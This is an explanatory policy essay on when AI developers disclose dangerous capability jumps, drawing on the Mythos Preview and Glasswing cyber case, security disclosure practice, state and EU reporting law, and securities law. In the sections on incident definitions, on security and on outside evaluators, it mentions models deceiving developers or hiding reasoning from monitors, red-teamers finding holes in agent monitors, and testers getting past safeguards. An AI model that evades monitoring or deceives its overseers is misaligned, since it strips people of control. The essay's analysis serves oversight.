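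Researchers usually measure the buffer by how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can strip out the safeguards. The main estimates come from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*; from its American counterpart, CAISI; and from Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*.

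| Source | Ability tested | Open models tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Releases of January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall | Best open models, January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
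| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6–7 months |

Some of the variation comes from the tests. On 70 short tasks, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated network, where a model has to carry an attack through 32 steps, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also warned that it could not predict from its estimates whether open models would soon repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Epoch AI's later figure suggests that open models had not fully repeated them by August.

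Price also matters to attackers. One long attempt at the simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At advertised prices, the same amount of text would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

These lags run from one release to another, but defenders who hear nothing before the release of a closed model have no way of using the months before it. Suppose that a widely available copy arrives M months after a developer first has a capability, and that the developer discloses it after d months. The buffer that outsiders can use is

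B = M − d.

If a rival would take six months to copy the capability, disclosing after one month leaves defenders five months to prepare, and disclosing after four leaves them two. Early disclosure may also help the rival copy it sooner, because it gives the rival something to aim at. Disclosing after one month still leaves defenders more time than disclosing after four, unless it brings the copy forward by three months or more.

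### Whether the news speeds imitation

OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released the comparable R1 on January 20, 2025, which was 130 days later and 34 days after the date Epoch AI gives for the full version of o1. From these dates, it looks as if OpenAI showed that the approach worked and DeepSeek promptly followed.

However, OpenAI had released a model as well as disclosing a capability. DeepSeek's researchers could question o1-preview, study its answers and read OpenAI's general description of how it had trained the model. They would have learned much less from a bare statement that a model could reason. They may also have had the idea before the release. Reports about OpenAI's reasoning research had circulated since the Q* story of November 2023, and the interval is 14 months if counted from those reports.

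The Chinese company Z.ai is a better test of the effect of news alone. On August 14, 2026, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai warned that its new model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks as a result. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company trained GLM-5.3 specifically on hacking tasks in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into attacks.

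For the first 63 of those 129 days, the public had Anthropic's test results and a few examples but no access to a Mythos-class model from the company. Z.ai may therefore have decided to train for hacking in response to the news. It may equally have been an obvious next step, since Z.ai's previous model was already the best open one at hacking.

The two intervals are almost identical, but they could easily have occurred if the announcements had made no difference, so they are not good evidence of how long imitation takes. Open models trail closed ones by about four to seven months in any case. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. A gap of 130 days is near the short end of both ranges.

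When a rival matches a capability soon after its disclosure, the disclosure may not be the cause. AISI considers GPT-5.5's jump in hacking ability comparable to that of Mythos Preview, and both models appeared in April 2026. OpenAI could hardly have planned and trained such a model in the weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Companies that buy the same chips, read the same papers and hire from each other tend to reach similar results at similar times. The cases people remember are also a biased sample, because they forget the announcements that no rival matched.

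To tell whether a rival reacted to an announcement or was already making the same progress, a researcher would need to know when the rival changed its plans. That date would be far more informative than a release date. The announcement can't have prompted Z.ai's hacking training if the training started before April 7, but it probably did if the company moved staff and chips to the project later that month.

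Even without them, we can calculate how large the effect would have to be for early disclosure to backfire. Ignoring the March leak, if Anthropic had said nothing until it released Fable 5 on June 9, defenders would have had 66 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 instead of 129. The April announcement therefore shortened their buffer only if it brought GLM-5.3 forward by more than 63 days. That is possible, but it would mean the news saved Z.ai about a third of the 192 or more days it would otherwise have needed.

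### What software security has learned about disclosure

Security researchers have faced a smaller version of this problem for decades. Publishing a flaw helps attackers, but keeping it secret lets the software vendor delay a patch. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) studied how disclosure affects this delay, using records from CERT, which coordinates responses to flaws, and the website SecurityFocus. They found that a vendor's probability of releasing a patch at any given moment was nearly two and a half times as high after disclosure. They also found that vendors responded faster to severe flaws, and that open-source vendors responded faster than others.

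To illustrate that ratio, suppose a vendor has a 1 percent chance of patching a secret flaw on any given day. The chance that the flaw has been patched would reach 50 percent after about 69 days. At 2.5 percent a day, it would reach 50 percent after about 27 days. These daily rates are invented, and the real ones vary widely between vendors.

The result applies only partly to a capability jump. A published flaw belongs to a particular vendor, whose customers know whom to blame. News of a model's general ability to break into browsers and operating systems puts a little pressure on each of thousands of organisations, and each can hope that the attacker will start with another.

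Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has tried a form of disclosure closer to announcing a capability. It gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and allows another 30 days for users to install the fix if the vendor meets the deadline. Since July 29, 2025, it has also published a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. According to *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025), the notices give the vendor or project, the product, the date of the report and the date when the 90 days expire. They leave out the technical details.

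Willis (2025), who announced the trial for Google, explained that a fix often stalls on its way to users. After a chipmaker fixes its driver, phone owners remain exposed until the phone's maker adopts the fix and they install it. Early notice lets the phone's maker ask the chipmaker about the fix before it is ready.

The notices could also help attackers decide where to look. Schneier, a security expert, had mixed feelings about the change. The public table in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) was still growing in November 2026, with several flaws reported to Apple on October 30. It records what Google reported and when, but not whether companies further down the chain now ship fixes sooner. Measuring that would require comparing how long fixes took to reach users before and after July 2025.

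A software fix also discloses the flaw it repairs, and AI has made that disclosure more dangerous. An attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong and attack people who haven't updated. This used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from eight of them without help. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, the model produced eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. By October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, to turn Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

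It is customary to withhold a flaw's details for some weeks after a patch, on the assumption that attackers need them. Where a cheap model can reconstruct those details, withholding them protects users less, so installing the patch quickly matters more. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the company explained that it was opening some of them early because other software makers urgently needed to act.

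### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's programme for defenders, Project Glasswing, is the largest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer. CyberScoop reported that by June 2026 it had grown from about 50 organisations to about 200, and that the new members were in 15 countries.

In October, the company moved them all into a wider scheme in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives the results of a test on 50 hacking tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked every task for users outside the scheme, 46 at the most restricted level, and none at the middle level, where the model completed 34.

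Partners who owned their code made quick progress. By late May, they had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. It credits both the models and its own better methods of directing them. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla also warns other teams that they may have to put everything else aside.

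By October, Anthropic was reporting that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. This figure came from a survey of some of the partners, and the company expected the true impact to be at least five times higher, but outsiders can't check either number.

They can follow the open-source projects more closely. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of flaws that its models have found in such software, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied an early version to a security mailing list. Combined with Anthropic's May update, these give two snapshots:

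| Open-source flaws, all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of reported flaws not known to be patched nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of the 4,458 are false alarms, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true backlog is smaller.

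Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the low number of patches: many reports were still within the 90-day window, its count missed some unannounced fixes, and maintainers were overloaded, with several asking it to slow down. By November, the 90 days had passed for everything reported before August, so the overload is the most likely main cause. Anthropic's security contractors are also a bottleneck, as they have reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates.

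Maintainers' overload limits what a longer buffer can achieve. At the average pace between the two snapshots, they would have patched about 200 of the reported flaws in the 63 days between the April announcement and the release of Fable 5. Paying people to check reports and write patches might have protected more software than another month of secrecy. At the launch, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

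How long the partners kept their head start depends on which models count as a match. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month, and OpenAI released a version for security work on May 7, according to HaystackID. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came out in August and led on one published test, but on Epoch AI's broader measure of hacking ability, it matched closed models from six or seven months earlier. If Epoch AI counted back from August, those models came out before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

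Z.ai briefly copied Anthropic's caution by giving selected security companies access to GLM-5.3 during a two-week delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai's guardrails were temporary. The software developer jyn thinks the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash ended the head start, because anyone with some savings can run it day and night with almost no human involvement.

### Disputes over the evidence

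A week after the April announcement, Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge. What Comes Next May Push Us Beyond* called the decision to hold the model back responsible but described the published evidence as a highlight reel. Anthropic had reported that contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 cases, but not how often the model flagged code that was fine. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort them, which makes it less useful to attackers and more of a burden for defenders. The essay adds that the security company Aisle reproduced many of the published examples with smaller models that anyone could use. For those flaws, Glasswing's partners had less of a head start than the announcement implied.

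Schneier also objects to the choice of partners. Language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and the makers of that software got access. Medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banks' software resemble the training data less. An attacker who knows such a system well could supply the expertise the model lacks, but the system's defenders had no access to the model. Schneier would have given access to academic researchers and specialists in these fields.

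Anthropic has since answered part of the criticism. In May, it reported that 90.6 percent of the serious candidate flaws its reviewers had checked were real, and by November the figure for all candidates checked was 94.2 percent. But Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, found something "fishy" about the data and objected that almost nothing had been patched.

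The security company VulnCheck has followed the project since April. According to its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner. They rejected 19 and rated the other six low in severity. The scanner's findings are checked less before they reach maintainers, so this is a harsher test than the one behind the 94.2 percent, and it covers only curl. Still, contractors and maintainers can clearly disagree about what counts as a flaw, and only the maintainers have to fix it.

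VulnCheck and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, both report 217 fixes. That is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the dashboard's total is 629. VulnCheck also tracked 442 numbered public flaws credited to Anthropic, so 217 is probably too low.

VulnCheck also reports that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws, which could mean that the flaws were of little use to them or that defenders closed them in time. The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, which VulnCheck takes as evidence that findings sit too long before anyone acts on them. If other people are finding the same flaws independently, the increase is also a sign that the buffer is running out.

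### Telling defenders first

In Glasswing, one company discovered the capability, decided who should hear about it and chose which software to defend first. Schneier considers this too much power for a private firm. Two years earlier, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) had proposed dividing the work, using the way security researchers report flaws as a model.

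Their process has three roles. A finder, usually the developer but sometimes an outside researcher, reports evidence that a model has a capability with both harmful and protective uses. A coordinator inside the US government receives the reports and passes the important ones to defenders. The defenders are agencies assigned to particular dangers, along with the companies they work with. They analyse the capability and respond before the public hears of it. If a hacking capability were found before release, the developer and government could use the model to look for flaws in critical infrastructure. If a tool made it easier to design pathogens, agencies could follow its progress and gradually prepare countermeasures.

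A coordinator could have told hospitals' suppliers and makers of control systems about Mythos Preview, as well as Anthropic's business partners. It could also have noticed that Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting similar jumps in the same month, which neither company could easily have learned from the other in advance. Defenders could have inferred from this that the capability was about to spread.

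O'Brien and colleagues partly acknowledge the proposal's practical difficulties. Definitions of a dangerous capability are vague. Companies that fear being punished for silence might report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, as has happened with reports of child abuse material. For new dangers such as deceptive models, no agency is clearly responsible. And as with open-source maintainers, passing on a warning achieves little if the recipients have no staff to act on it.

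### Delay and the larger shock

The argument for holding back a model is that defenders with access can work while attackers don't have it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* objects that the company keeps advancing in the meantime, using each new model internally to build a stronger one. If a model has goals nobody intended, or serves only a few people, it can pass those goals on to the next. A safety check before public release then comes too late. The gap between the company's models and those the public has seen also keeps growing, which gives society less chance to understand and respond.

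Epoch AI equates the four-month lag of open models with 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That implies progress of roughly 2 points a month. If a company revealed nothing for a year, its staff would see steady improvement, but the public would be surprised by a jump of about 24 points, three times the difference between those two models. If using AI to do AI research doubled the pace, the jump would be six times that difference.

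People disagree about whether so large a gap could open. Sceptics expect competition to prevent it because a company needs revenue and investors, customers often settle for a slightly weaker model at a much lower price, and several companies are likely to make similar progress at once. If capabilities also accelerate predictably, outsiders will not be very surprised.

People who worry about secret progress reply that these pressures weaken once models do most of the research. The company then depends less on selling its best model, can raise money from a few well-informed investors, and needs fewer employees who know the full extent of its progress. An employee who raised the alarm might be dismissed because so many people have exaggerated before. The episode might also last only months, too short a time for governments to react.

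The AI Futures essay concedes that delaying public access to a model probably reduces misuse in the near term, but judges the effects unclear over one to five years and likely harmful beyond that. It also concedes that the help a released model gives to rivals' research is plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing it. It therefore recommends that a company not delay public release unless it also slows development and internal use.

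The essay's view that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it is harder to accept. It rests on a judgement that models at this level pose little risk of global catastrophe. But a much smaller attack can still close a hospital, and maintainers had barely begun to fix the flaws the model had found. Safeguards might have blocked most misuse, as they later did in Fable 5, but Anthropic did not think it had good enough ones in April.

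Disclosing a capability without releasing the model partly addresses each concern. Attackers learn that the capability exists, but they must wait for a copy of the model or build their own. The public can adjust its expectations in steps, and governments can ask questions before the next model arrives. If the company in the year-long example published its best internal scores every three months, outsiders would see four jumps of 6 points each instead of one of 24.

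Publishing a score would leave much of the AI Futures objection unanswered. The essay argues that even a limited release to partners loses most of the benefits of a public one, because wide use reveals what a model can really do and keeps power from concentrating in a few hands. A published score has neither effect, and the company could still use the model to build the next one. But outsiders would at least know how fast the gap was growing while they could still object.

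## What regulators, evaluators and investors must be told

None of the main American or European rules for AI developers requires a company to tell the public about a capability jump when it first observes one. A company must report when it releases a model, assesses certain risks, has a serious accident or trains a model with a very large amount of computing power. Listed companies also have duties to investors under securities law, which have applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. A developer that keeps a model in-house can avoid triggering most of these duties.

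### What prompts a report

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) covers any developer that has started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.

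By the day it deploys a new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This exception can be hard to apply to a limited release. Many of Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the system card appeared on April 7. Whether the law required a report when they started depends on whether they were mainly evaluating the model or already using it to secure their own software.

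A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. An earlier draft, from August 2025, went further by including an "internal use assessment publication" provision, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). Later amendments removed risk assessments for internally used models and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

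The law also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include death or injury resulting from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases such a risk.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definitions but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. A developer needs the regulator's agreement to follow a different schedule for its internal-use summaries. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate.

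The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, but audits start in 2028.

The European Union sets a lower threshold, 10^25 operations. A developer whose model reaches it must notify the EU's AI Office without delay, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP. The AI Act allows at most two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will, so the notice may come before training ends.

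Developers can meet the Act's other duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code's safety chapter might shape expectations worldwide. The chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits developers to light testing at points they set in advance, such as when they reach a given amount of training or widen access. They must also complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the EU market.

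They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. None of the three state laws requires such a forecast.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25, with notice to the AI Office |
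| Release | Public report by release day | Same | Same | Full assessment first; report to the AI Office |
| Internal use | Confidential summary every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Same, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Same, to the state emergency management agency | Light tests at points the developer sets |
| Incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, also to the Attorney General | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

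All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules since August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### A research model that is never released

Suppose a large developer trains a model that does most of the developer's research, and never gives outsiders access to it. The three state laws don't require the developer to publish a report on the model, because the developer never deploys it.

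The developer also has no incident to report unless something goes wrong, and the definitions of an incident are narrow. A breach like the one at Australia's Medicare might not have counted, since it caused no known injury. Deception by the model can count without any injury, so an internal model that hides its reasoning from the people monitoring it could qualify. But the state laws exclude deception in a test designed to provoke it, and the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk.

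That leaves the quarterly summary, which may reveal little. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or by escaping control. A model that makes research several times faster does none of these things by itself, so the developer could accurately report low catastrophic risk without saying how much sooner its next model would arrive.

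The wording also covers only "any assessment" that the developer has made. The duty to make one comes mostly from a framework that the developer writes and can change, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A framework that promises regular tests of research ability would therefore lead to more informative summaries than one that doesn't mention them.

Timing is a smaller problem. If jumps are equally likely on any day, a quarterly summary reaches the regulator about 45 days after the jump on average. Mythos Preview was publicly announced 42 days after its first internal use, so a fixed quarterly date would have had about a 46 percent chance (42 days out of 91) of falling between the two.

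The regulator may not be able to pass the warning on. California's law expressly lets officials send incident reports and employee complaints to the federal government, but that provision omits the internal-use summaries, and the law requires the office to restrict access to them. New York's law lets its office share the summaries with other government bodies, but it applies only to models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, so it wouldn't cover a model built and used only in San Francisco.

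In Europe, the developer may have to notify the AI Office during training because of the computing power involved. But it's uncertain how far the AI Act covers this model, because the Act mainly governs models that developers put on the European market, and a recital suggests that purely internal use doesn't always count as doing so. The code refers to models that signatories develop or use as well as those they sell, which would favour including this one. If the model were only used internally, the developer would never have to complete the full assessment required before market placement.

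A real case resembles this example. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had described an unreleased model with a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Staff used it heavily for coding and other work. The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't plan to release, and that it saw signs of faster automated research. In the same report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". The public learned of Model 2 because Anthropic published this report. The state laws would have allowed a confidential summary instead, unless the company had promised more in its own framework.

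Employees who know of such a model have some protection if they report it. The Illinois act protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the state or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. It doesn't mention journalists. A researcher on another team who noticed the jump would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

### What investors must hear

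American law does not require a listed company to disclose all important news immediately. The Supreme Court held in Basic v. Levinson (1988) that "silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading." But the law does forbid half-truths. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the Court compared silence to a child not telling its parents that it ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that it had dessert.

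A developer can therefore usually stay silent about an internal model. But if it tells investors that its research is advancing at the usual pace while a model is doing most of that research several times faster, it may have to correct that impression. A policy of not commenting on unreleased models, whether the news is good or bad, is safer than making occasional reassuring remarks.

The law covers only material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For uncertain events, courts consider both the probability and the size of the effect. A 20 percent chance that an internal model will raise the company's value by half is worth 10 percent of its current value, which few investors would ignore. A capability that earns the company nothing, such as designing pathogens, may not be material, however dangerous it is.

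A publicly traded company must file a report within four business days of certain events, such as a change of chief executive or a cybersecurity incident that it has judged material. A new capability is not one of these events. Anthropic would therefore have to report a material theft of an unreleased model within days, but could wait for a quarterly or annual report to discuss what the model can do. Those reports must cover known trends likely to affect the business.

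A company and its employees also can't sell its shares while withholding material news from the buyers. For a listed developer, this may be a stronger reason to disclose than any AI law. If hundreds of staff know about a jump and want to sell shares, the company must either bar them from trading or make the news public.

The rules for a first sale of shares are stricter. The prospectus, the document offered to buyers, must describe the business and its main risks, and investors can sue over a material omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic first sent a draft confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could review it before investors saw it.

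Prospectuses usually describe risks as things that "could" happen, which can mislead investors if they already have. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a suit against Alphabet over filings that described a security risk as hypothetical after Google had found a real flaw. An AI developer would have a similar problem if it warned investors that its models could evade monitoring when one had already done so.

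A company preparing to go public may also have to delay an announcement. It must limit its publicity before selling shares, because the SEC may treat an exciting announcement as an early attempt to attract buyers. It can generally keep publishing ordinary factual news about its business, but a dramatic demonstration of a secret model would be riskier. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, noted that Anthropic was reportedly preparing its sale when it withheld Mythos Preview in April. She thought the unusual decision to withhold the model could pay off in the long run.

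An SEC rule called Regulation FD bars a listed company from giving material news only to analysts or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it. If the company tells them deliberately, it must tell the public at the same time. If it tells them by accident, it must tell the public promptly, usually within 24 hours. The rule doesn't stop a developer from briefing a regulator, or a software maintainer who has agreed to keep the news confidential. A listed developer can therefore still legally disclose in stages, but a partner that also owns its shares would need to sign a confidentiality agreement and avoid trading.

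EU law, by contrast, requires a company whose shares trade on an EU market to publish inside information about itself as soon as possible. Inside information is precise, not yet public, and likely to move the share price significantly. The company may delay to protect a legitimate interest, as long as the delay doesn't mislead the public and the information stays confidential. It must publish at once if a rumour is accurate enough to show that the information has leaked.

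If Anthropic had been listed in the EU and the news was price-sensitive, the European rule would probably have required it to make a full statement in March, after the Mythos leak. In the United States, it could have declined to comment. The EU relaxed its rule in June 2026, so companies no longer have to publish each intermediate step of a long process. A developer might argue that a model still in training is such a step, but that would be harder to argue for a finished model that its staff use every day. The European rule doesn't apply to developers listed only in the United States.

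### Alternatives to waiting for release

Some AI safety researchers argue that release is the wrong trigger for reporting, even for models that developers plan to sell. Companies hurry to launch models, so staff would rush any report that could delay a launch. A rule tied to release also implies that a model is safe until then, although most of the risk may come from internal use. Such a rule may encourage a company to keep its best model to itself, because it makes release more burdensome.

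Under the proposal, companies would ideally report every quarter, or within about a month of each release. The reports would also have to cover any internal model that was clearly more capable than the company's public ones and had been in use longer than a set period. The company could wait a few months before publishing, to avoid revealing its launch plans.

The same researchers would not require a report before a model's first internal use. Such a requirement would make the rush even worse, and it would be hard to say when use began, because developers train and deploy their models in overlapping stages. Under quarterly reporting, the last model's results serve as evidence about the next. That works only if progress is gradual and existing safety measures could handle a somewhat stronger model.

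In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, proposed that developers tell the public much earlier, when they first observe that a model has reached a major new capability. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, they call transparency "the key to making AI go well", arguing that people can't deliberate about rules for something they don't know exists. The article also quotes Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who wants disclosure closer to "when the capabilities are noticed" so that the public can prepare.

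In 2025, Kokotajlo argued that developing human-level AI in secret would be dangerous and wrong. Only a few people inside the company would be able to notice that the system had goals nobody intended, and they would be working under pressure and would share the same blind spots. Secrecy would also give those few people a great deal of power. Telling the public what the system can do, and why the company thinks it is safe, would let far more experts look for mistakes.

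Requiring disclosure when a capability is first observed would have been awkward for Mythos Preview, because most of its early research contributions proved smaller on inspection than they first seemed. A developer could comply by announcing what it had measured and how sure it was, then correcting the statement later. The hacking results were clear much sooner, and the rule would have given the public notice of them weeks before April. The rule doesn't settle how much detail is safe to publish.

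Charnock and colleagues fill in what a report should contain. They divide the information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and pick out four questions as the most useful for the least burden:

- How do internal models differ from public ones in important areas, such as hacking?
- What safety measures apply to them?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?
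- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?

For the research model in the example, a regulator would learn far more from the first and third answers than from a statement that catastrophic risk was low. If people began reviewing a smaller share of changes, that would be an early sign that the model was taking over its own development.

The proposal by Charnock and colleagues that developers report on every significant change, and otherwise every 90 days, also addresses an industry complaint. When the EU code was in draft, a submission to German lawmakers objected that six-monthly reports would produce redundant paperwork and take engineers away from safety work. It called for updates only after a major shift in a model's risk. Charnock and colleagues would let a developer largely reaffirm its last report if little had changed. They suggest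 treating a change as significant if it undermines the company's published argument that its internal use is safe.

### Security and trade secrets

A developer can object that reports show rivals and thieves what to copy or steal. A list of safeguards could even help a misaligned model evade them. A reader commenting on the Transformer article argues that governments that force disclosure may drive models "underground", and that transparency gets harder as states treat AI as a matter of national security.

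Charnock and colleagues reply that most of the useful information is less sensitive than it sounds. Saying that a company monitors its coding agents doesn't reveal how to fool the monitor, and OpenAI has already published a description of its own system. Companies can give the rest to regulators or evaluators through the secure channels that financial auditors use. But Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality doesn't solve every problem. A company with weak safeguards will still not want a regulator to know, and may avoid examining its own practices closely if it has to report what it finds.

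The state laws already let a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Trade secrecy is therefore a reason to limit detail, but it gives a developer little justification for hiding that a capability exists. Redaction is less useful when the main fear is that rivals will race once they learn of the capability.

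The security objection is strongest in biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from an association of leading AI developers, sorts test information into three tiers:

| Tier | Who receives it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted agencies, researchers and other developers | Detailed threat scenarios, full methods, detailed results |
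| 3 | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific weaknesses, training data, private test sets |

The disclosure tier can depend on the evaluation result. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, the Forum suggests researchers may choose to publish little more than an overall risk level. Some of the experts it consulted wanted more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. The public would then get more detail about harmless models than about dangerous ones.

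That arrangement is probably right for a pathogen, because details help attackers and are of little use to most people. But hospitals and makers of protective equipment would need to know roughly what kind of threat to prepare for, as well as the risk level. They could learn this through the second tier if they were included in it. The Forum wrote its tiers only for biology. They fit hacking less well, because software maintainers need to know the specific weaknesses that the third tier would withhold. They hardly fit automated research, where there is no recipe to hide from attackers.

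The Forum also allows information to move between tiers. Developers may share a specific weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Without a fixed date, a developer has no natural moment to reveal an old secret, and the delay could easily become permanent.

### Outside evaluators

An evaluator with access can check a developer's report, which answers the objection that nobody can. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request before SB 53, called this approach "trust but verify". It found widespread secrecy in the industry and recommended both published information and independent checks. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any.

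METR's assessment of internal agents at four companies in early 2026, the most ambitious check so far, was voluntary. Charnock and colleagues describe it as the first of its kind across companies. It covered the risk of rogue deployments, which neither a release report nor a sales prospectus would normally address. Because METR had access to all four companies, it could describe the industry's position without making any one of them look worse for cooperating. That weakens one reason for staying silent, although a company can still refuse to take part next time.

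Giving outside testers access can also reveal weaknesses the developer missed. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found ways to get past unreleased versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and the companies used the results to strengthen them. Neither exercise required anyone to publish the attack methods while they still worked.

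From 2028, Illinois will require developers to let an outside auditor see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer may insist that the auditor read documents on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

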